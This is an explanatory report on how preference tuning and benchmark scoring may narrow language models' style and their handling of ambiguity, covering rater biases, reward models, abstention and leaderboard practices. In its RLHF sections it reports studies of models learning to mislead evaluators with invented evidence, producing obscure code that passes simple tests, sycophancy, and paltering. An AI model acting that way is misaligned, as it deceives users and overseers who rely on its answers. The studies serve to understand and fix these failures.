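# How preference tuning and benchmark scoring narrow a language model's style, and the effect on ambiguity and mixed intent

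## What preference tuning is, and what counts as ambiguity or mixed intent

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People, or models used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones. The method helped turn text predictors into usable assistants, but many people suspect that it also leaves models with a narrow range of styles and a strong tendency toward plain, explicit prose. If so, models should do badly when good writing has to allow two readings, hint at something, or serve several purposes at once.

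### From base model to chat assistant

Training starts with a base model. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how a network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, while training adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any sort of document, which makes it versatile but not very useful as an assistant. Given a quiz question, it may continue with more quiz questions, because many web pages do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. That paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and most later assistants broadly follow its method.

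Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and built a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts with answers the contractors had written. After this stage, the model responds to a request instead of continuing its text, and its style is similar to that of the people who wrote the examples.

Preference tuning uses judgements of which answer is better to make a model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered such judgements. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

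In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. A term called the KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, including the restraint on drift.

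Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. By 2026, the preferences used in training could be even less directly tied to particular people. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses the term RLHF for training against a ready-made reward model with no new human labels, and it penalizes overlong answers. A change of style after preference tuning may therefore come from the raters' taste, an older reward model, or a developer's decision about length.

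Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. It trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, which changes how reliably the model solves them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a "deterministic rule-based verifier". Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives a unit test (a small program that checks a piece of code) and an exact-match check as examples. Such a verifier can confirm that a sum is right, but it can't determine whether a condolence note struck the right tone.

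*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole pipeline of this kind at the Allen Institute for AI, from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute released the training data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so outsiders can test the model before and after each stage. The team also built the preference data for its chat version to encourage concise answers, so if that version is terse after DPO, that is partly by design.

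### Several readings, too few details, unstated meanings

A text is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning. "The chicken is ready to eat", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), can mean that the chicken is ready to be eaten or that it is ready to eat something.

A text is vague, rather than ambiguous, when it says too little to settle what it claims. When a company writes "We will be in touch soon", the word "soon" has one meaning but no clear limit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to cover both conditions, since many disputed words are both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still faces borderline cases. The distinction still matters when studying how models write, because a writer can be vague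 just by saying less but has to construct a line with two good readings. A model could therefore lose the ability to write double meanings and still produce plenty of vague filler.

An underspecified request leaves out something the assistant needs to know. "Book a table for Friday" contains no ambiguous word, but it leaves out the time and the number of guests. An assistant can ask, guess, or offer alternatives. A written scene can leave details open, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that an image generator given "a woman in a kitchen" must choose her age, her clothes and the style of the cupboards, because a picture has to show them.

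Subtext is meaning that a text implies without stating. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Her reply means no, although it doesn't state a refusal. The philosopher H. P. Grice named this implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that a speaker can usually cancel it. Barb could have cancelled hers by adding that she might be able to leave early. Her reply is not ambiguous in that conversation, because Alan knows what she means. So a person or a model may handle hints well but double meanings badly, or the reverse.

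Mixed intent covers messages that have several aims, or that mean different things to different readers. A person who says "You shouldn't have" on receiving a gift is thanking the giver and disclaiming any expectation of a present. If the gift is a singing plastic fish, the remark is also a joke for everyone else in the room. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, attribute much of this to people using language to pass on information and manage a relationship at the same time. For example, a guest who says "If you could pass the salt, that would be awesome" is asking for the salt without giving an order.

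Their best-known case involves two kinds of listener. A driver who has run a red light would like to bribe the police officer but cannot tell whether the officer is honest. Let the bribe cost c₀, the ticket c₁ and an arrest for bribery c₂, in rising order, and let q be the share of honest officers. The driver's average costs are then:

| What the driver does | Honest officer | Corrupt officer | Average cost |
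| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers nothing | ticket | ticket | c₁ |
| Offers money outright | arrest | goes free for the bribe | q·c₂ + (1 − q)·c₀ |
| Hints at "taking care of it here" | ticket | goes free for the bribe | q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ |

As long as some officers are corrupt and others are honest, hinting at a bribe is the driver's best option. The hint must be plain enough for a corrupt officer to act on, but too indirect for an honest one to prove anything in court. If it is too vague, the driver gets the ticket anyway, and if it is too direct, the driver risks arrest.

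A similar balance appears in more innocent settings, such as the parlour game *Dixit*. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to study calibrated ambiguity, which is wording open enough to invite different interpretations but constrained enough for people to understand. One player, the storyteller, picks a card with a surreal picture and gives a clue. The others add cards of their own that might fit, and after a shuffle they vote for the one they believe is the storyteller's. The storyteller succeeds only if some players, but not all, find the right card. For a picture of a woman in a long blue cloak, a clue that describes the cloak would lead everyone to the card, and "life" would help nobody. "Let it go", from the film *Frozen*, might work if only some players make the connection.

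### Variety across answers and multiplicity within one

Suppose a model supplies a clue for the same *Dixit* card sixteen times. Its clues can differ from one another, and each clue can have several readings. People often run these two properties together, but every combination is possible:

| | One reading per clue | Several readings per clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen different clues | literal descriptions of sixteen details | sixteen different allusions |
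| The same clue sixteen times | one caption, repeated | one pun, repeated |

Sixteen different literal clues are varied but unambiguous. Sixteen copies of one pun are ambiguous but not varied.

Variety and ambiguity need separate measurements. To measure variety, a researcher compares many answers to one prompt. Diversity collapse is a fall in how much those answers differ. Style collapse is the related case in which a model's writing concentrates on a few registers, formats and phrasings, whatever the subject. To measure ambiguity, the researcher counts the ways people can reasonably read a single answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define ambiguity collapse as a failure in which the output leaves one reading where several would be legitimate. They exclude cases where context makes one sense clearly correct, and they accept that a model must often choose a reading to be useful.

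Confusing the two properties can hide a problem. In one of their examples, a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. Suppose the model ranks by productivity in half its runs and by leadership in the other half. A researcher who pooled the runs would find healthy variety, but the manager sees only one run, in which the model confidently names one applicant without mentioning that "qualified" could mean something else.

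The distinction also matters for training, because a rater who compares two replies can notice a double meaning in either one but can't tell whether the model told the same joke to its last thousand users. Ratings of single answers don't directly measure variety across answers, so any protection for that variety has to come from elsewhere in the training, such as the penalty on drift.

Steerability, meaning how well a model adopts a style or perspective when told to, complicates both measurements. A model that writes in one flat register by default may still produce a sly, many-sided paragraph on request, which tests of default behaviour alone would miss.

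### Four claims inside one hypothesis

People already use these models for work in which range and open wording matter. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's comparison data, 45.6% were requests for generated text and another 11.2% were for brainstorming. One illustrative prompt was for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Diplomats deliberately draft clauses that are open to interpretation so that states with divergent interests can agree, and a model that rewrote such a clause to have one clear meaning could undo the agreement. Advice on how to decline an invitation or correct a senior colleague often depends on what to leave unsaid.

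Ambiguity matters even more when people ask a model to interpret a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance dispute in which Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT on whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. They also cite a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, an education non-profit, that explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as a yearning for the past and a hope of reunion with Daisy. That reading is fair, but the explanation gives a student little reason to look for another.

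Gur-Arieh and colleagues blame training in part, arguing that its objectives push models towards a single confident interpretation and penalise hedging. Their paper is conceptual, so this is a diagnosis in need of testing. In its full form, the hypothesis about preference tuning contains four claims:

1. Raters and tests reward clarity. Between two answers that are otherwise equally good, the explicit one tends to score higher than the one that leaves something open.
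2. Optimisation enlarges that reward. A mild lean in the judgements becomes a much stronger habit in the model.
3. The model's range narrows. Its answers to the same prompt grow more alike, and its writing settles into fewer styles.
4. Tasks that need ambiguity or mixed intent suffer. The tuned model does worse at them than it would have done without preference tuning.

Each step from raters' preferences to a loss of ambiguity could fail. Raters may favour clarity mostly in answers about tax or medicine, and a model could learn to be plain there and oblique in fiction. Developers also saw the risk of narrowing and tried to limit it with the drift penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a way to maintain diversity and keep a model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How well the penalty works is an empirical question. A model with a narrow style might also be very good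 at double meanings but write them all in that style.

If a chat model writes literal-minded fiction, preference tuning may be the cause, but so may the examples in SFT or the later rewards for checkable answers. The base model may also have been no better. Comparing a released assistant with human writers can show that the assistant is narrow or literal, but finding the cause requires comparing checkpoints of one model, before and after each training stage, on the same task.

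## What human raters reward

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers and a record of which answer was judged better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. The annotators for HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, instead gave each answer separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, so researchers can form pairs by comparing the ratings.

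According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the makers of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators because earlier human labels were of low quality. A pattern in UltraFeedback is therefore evidence about GPT-4's choices, and only indirectly about people's.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to give each answer a number, but the data contain only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

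P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues) lists InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that used this method. Other developers fit their reward models directly to ratings.

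Suppose raters see many pairs in which one answer is plain and the other leaves something open, and they pick the plain one 60% of the time. The reward scores that best fit these choices put the plain answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. That gap is the same whether every rater slightly prefers plain answers or 60% of raters always prefer them and 40% never do, so the scores reflect the average preference without showing how much raters disagree.

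A rater's choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. If raters preferred the plain answers and those happened to be longer, a reward model that scored only length would fit the choices almost as well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a case of this kind and proves which bias among labellers leads to a reward that favours agreeing with the user over being correct.

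### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after its prompting method, argue that raters lean towards text that feels familiar. They start from psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They call the result typicality bias. To measure it, they use a base model's probabilities as a gauge of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

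r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's real usefulness and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and α is the weight raters put on that probability. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher score.

For the main test, they took 6,874 HelpSteer pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The difference between the two answers' averages predicted which one annotators had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, so an answer one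 standard deviation more typical than the other would win about 59% of the time.

That effect is moderate, and answers matched for correctness can still differ in quality. A correct answer may be clumsy or badly organised, and clumsy text often has a low probability under a base model too. Typicality was the only predictor in the matched test, so the result can't distinguish a preference for familiar text from a preference for fluent writing.

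Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of this data had no separate correctness ratings, so the result may arise because better answers are more predictable. GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback.

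If the bias is real, collecting more of the same data won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, because it is present in the raters' choices.

Matching on correctness works worst for stories and jokes, where "correct" means little. Yet Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to matter a lot there, as a tiebreaker among many good answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested stories directly in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, though with models as the judges. They gave 200 pairs of very short stories to the checkpoint from each training stage of two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how far each checkpoint's choice of the "better" story moved towards the more predictable one, with length held fixed.

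The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, while Zephyr's base model had no clear preference. Post-training barely changed either. The estimated preference for predictable stories didn't grow by as much as one point in any trained judge, though the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the most contrasting pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a strong preference for predictable fiction, at least in small model judges, and leaves open whether human readers have one.

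Familiar text isn't always clear. "We must have lunch sometime" is a predictable phrase, but it leaves open whether the speaker wants to have lunch. Typicality bias could therefore explain why a model's range narrows, but it is no particular reason for a model to avoid double meanings.

### Where the lighthouse keeper came from

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to find the training data behind one very visible habit, the repetition of the same few names, settings and professions in stories. They ran each of five near-identical prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times on each of four small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B Thinking. They used a smaller model to extract the characters' names, settings and professions from the 20,000 stories, then applied a statistical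 cut-off to identify a core of 11 very common words. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

They then looked for the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, which is public. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Model stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
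| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Ordinary fiction clearly isn't the source. Post-training data looks like a more likely source, especially for the names, but "Elias" is still about 46 times as common in the models' stories as in the stories in that data.

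Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, but most of these stories are in the SFT data because it contains far more fiction. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain how often the models use them. They found stories that could have taught the habit, but they didn't retrain the model without them to see whether it would still use the name Elias so often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) therefore overstates their work when it calls it an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

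The study also can't show that anyone preferred lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer where the data contained both an accepted and a rejected one. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the choices would not train a model to write more of them. Some of the choices weren't made by humans either. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, where 13.8% of the stories contained a core word, one of the higher rates among the sources.

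Hamilton and Mimno suggest a different explanation but leave it for others to test. Much of the fiction in the post-training data involves copyrighted characters or adult content. If alignment training steers a model away from both, a small number of harmless stories about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers could have a very large influence on the model's writing.

### Length, lists and fog

Researchers have long known that raters' choices correlate with answer length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest link. It is hard to tell whether people prefer length itself or other qualities that accompany it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people preferred the answer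 designed to be better 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked the same annotators again, but they caution that rewriting an answer to fit a word count may also change its quality.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to isolate features such as padding. GPT-4o first exaggerated one feature of an answer, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, controls for side effects of rewriting. The team scored the pairs with four reward models and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. For most features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain.

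| What the rewrite added | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| List formatting | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |

People rejected the padded answers about two times in three, so their apparent preference for length in ordinary data may largely be a preference for content. But people do like lists, as the reward models do. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, while three commercial chat models acting as judges chose it far more often than people did.

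Model judges also vary in their preference for longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers considerably more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less. When the human annotators called a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models leaned towards vague answers over specific ones, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which training rewards precision. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions about research on language technology in two ways, at roughly the same length. One instruction asked it to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without enough detail about any of them, and the other asked it to be concrete and go deeper into one aspect. Human judges usually preferred the specific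 version. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, because the questions needed expertise, so they knew what the study was about. Their weighted agreement was 85.7%. The team suspects that vague statements escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong.

These findings don't imply that reward models favour ambiguity. One of the paper's examples of a vague answer, that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", has only one reading. The experiment included nothing like a pun or a deliberately ambiguous diplomatic clause, and its questions were of a kind where vagueness is a fault. A model trained on these scores could develop a habit of writing vague overviews.

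*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are technically true) also became more frequent on a test called Marketplace.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether a model trained for approval becomes more correct or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people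 accepted as correct:

| Task | Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions | model of human verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own quick tests, which the programs often passed. An automatic test supplied the reward, so the unreadable code doesn't reflect anyone's taste, but approval still rose as the code became less clear.

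Later work cast doubt on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions then lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so training could reward arguments for being persuasive but had almost no way to reward them for being true.

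Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but correctness still didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

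Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, arguing that truncation is common in popular training software and that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source. But the false-positive figures come from training that assigned rewards without a way to check the facts, so they are weak evidence about RLHF done properly.

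### How much of "raters reward clarity" is measured

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific passages with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement. They disagreed sharply about which version seemed more trustworthy and authentic, and a single Bradley-Terry score would average out that disagreement. Because clarity is plainly a virtue in a scientific paper, these results are weak evidence about what raters prefer in a poem or a tactful refusal.

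*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on RLHF, asserts that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, but it argues this without measuring it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive. That supports the idea that raters reward confidence, which a writer can show as easily in an ambiguous sentence as in a plain one.

The measured preferences are for typical wording, for lists and, among three experts reading technical answers, for specific claims over vague ones. It is an assumption that raters prefer text with one meaning to text with two, and that this preference extends from factual answers to fiction, jokes and diplomacy. The rewriting method of Bharadwaj and colleagues could test both assumptions by having people compare two equally well-written versions of the same joke or condolence note, one that keeps its second meaning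 and one that spells it out or removes it.

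## What benchmarks and leaderboards reward

Developers score chat models with public tests and leaderboards as well as reward models, and the results influence what they train on, which version they release and what they advertise. Some tests accept only one answer to each question, some leaderboards rank models by human votes, and many tests use another language model to grade the answers. These methods encourage different habits, only some of which concern style.

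### One accepted answer

Suppose a test question has two readings. A model assigns the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and can answer correctly under either. The grader gives 1 point for the accepted answer and 0 for any other reply. Answering under the first reading scores 0.6 points on average, while replying with a clarifying question scores 0. Even with ten equally likely readings, answering under one of them would score higher on average, because it would have a 10% chance of getting the point and a clarifying question would have none.

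Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to replies such as "I don't know", then declining to answer is never the best policy, however uncertain the model is. They checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

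A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs L points, committing to the likelier reading earns 0.6 − 0.4L on average, which drops below zero once L passes 1.5:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for committing | Score for asking | Better policy | Confidence needed to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | commit | any |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | commit | above 50% |
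| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | ask | above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | ask | above 90% |

In general, answering pays when the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L).

Even with a penalty, a test that ends after one reply undervalues the question because it can't measure the benefit of what follows. In a real conversation, the user would respond and the model could then give the right answer. If the user's impatience with the delay subtracts c points, asking is worth 1 − c, which is more than 0.6 whenever c is below 0.4.

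Kalai and colleagues were mainly concerned with invented facts, and say that ambiguity falls outside their definition of an error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The scoring argument still applies, because a grader that accepts only one reading gives no credit for a clarifying question, whatever the reason for the model's uncertainty. But such a grader usually checks only the final answer, so it encourages a model to commit to one reading and has little direct effect on tone or phrasing.

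Right-or-wrong grading can also make an improvement look like a decline. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. They then had each model answer every question twice and decline to answer if its two replies disagreed. This simple safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score with a one-point penalty for errors from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four.

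The team also stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Penalties for wrong answers are harder to use in training than on a test. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started out right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, which they attribute to its accuracy improving during training. Too large a penalty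 can therefore train a model to say "I don't know" to almost every problem, including those it can solve.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

A user writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, which can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model should not answer outright. Some leave out necessary details or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. The team counted a reply as abstaining if it contained an admission of ignorance, a suitable caveat or a note about what was missing. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

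Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. To isolate its effect, two reasoning models were compared with the ordinary chat models they were made from, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions, and often invented the missing information. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and it became worse at abstaining on one set of maths problems.

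Both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't directly test reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it with Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. On most types of question, SFT and DPO made the model more willing to abstain, and the final RLVR stage made it less willing. But abstention on questions with missing details fell sharply during SFT. The researchers suspect that the SFT data contained too few such questions, and that rewarding clear-cut correct answers led the model to handle doubtful questions badly.

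In Tülu 3, preference tuning mostly helped, and the declines came from imitation and from rewards for checkable answers. These results don't fit the simple explanation that preference tuning makes models overcommit.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of reasoning and ordinary chat models. Every prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The reasoning models were all worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models also did worse than 83 human participants, though the participants had an easier task. They saw examples first and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the problem in their own replies.

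The reasoning models often wrote that information was missing, typically within the first quarter of their reasoning, and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues also found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that went on to give definite answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable.

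Reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage if the reward gives credit for abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by about 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points when the reward considered only correctness and by 9 points when it also penalized length. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline and then explain what was missing, and the model's refusals also improved on two tests it had not seen in training.

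### Leaderboards built on votes

Voters on Chatbot Arena, now often called LM Arena, compare whole answers, so presentation can affect a model's rank in a way that it can't on a multiple-choice test. In August 2024 the site's researchers tried to separate the two. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, started from the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into scores, and added terms for style. With length as the only style feature, the equation is

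log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ · (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Here β is each model's strength, and γ measures how strongly votes are associated with length. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes the measure proportional. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets a value of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gets only 0.02. The full version also included the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

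Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features.

The Arena's style adjustment can't prove that voters like length itself. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better, for example because they show useful working, and the adjustment would then count some of that quality as style. In a rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected padding, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. None of the Arena's style features measures whether an answer leaves room for a second reading, so the adjusted scores can't show how voters treat ambiguity.

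Leaderboards don't always favour wordiness. Lambert says in the RLHF course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that many people attribute the strong Arena ranking of Meta's Llama 3 to its being more succinct and clever than its rivals.

### The Llama 4 variant

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for the model called Maverick, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), records of the leaderboard version's contests showed longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

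LM Arena published more than 2,000 of those contests. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to update the rules.

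Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

LM Arena then added the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop from 2nd to 32nd suggests that tuning for voters can greatly improve a model's rank. The drop doesn't show how much of the gain came from emoji or length, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. None of these statements describes how Meta trained the variant.

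Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had also tested 27 private models on the Arena in the run-up to the launch. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the scores they chose, which inflates results even without any change in training. If 27 equally good models had scores with independent random errors of the same size, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. If the models differed in style, picking the winner would also favour whichever style voters liked.

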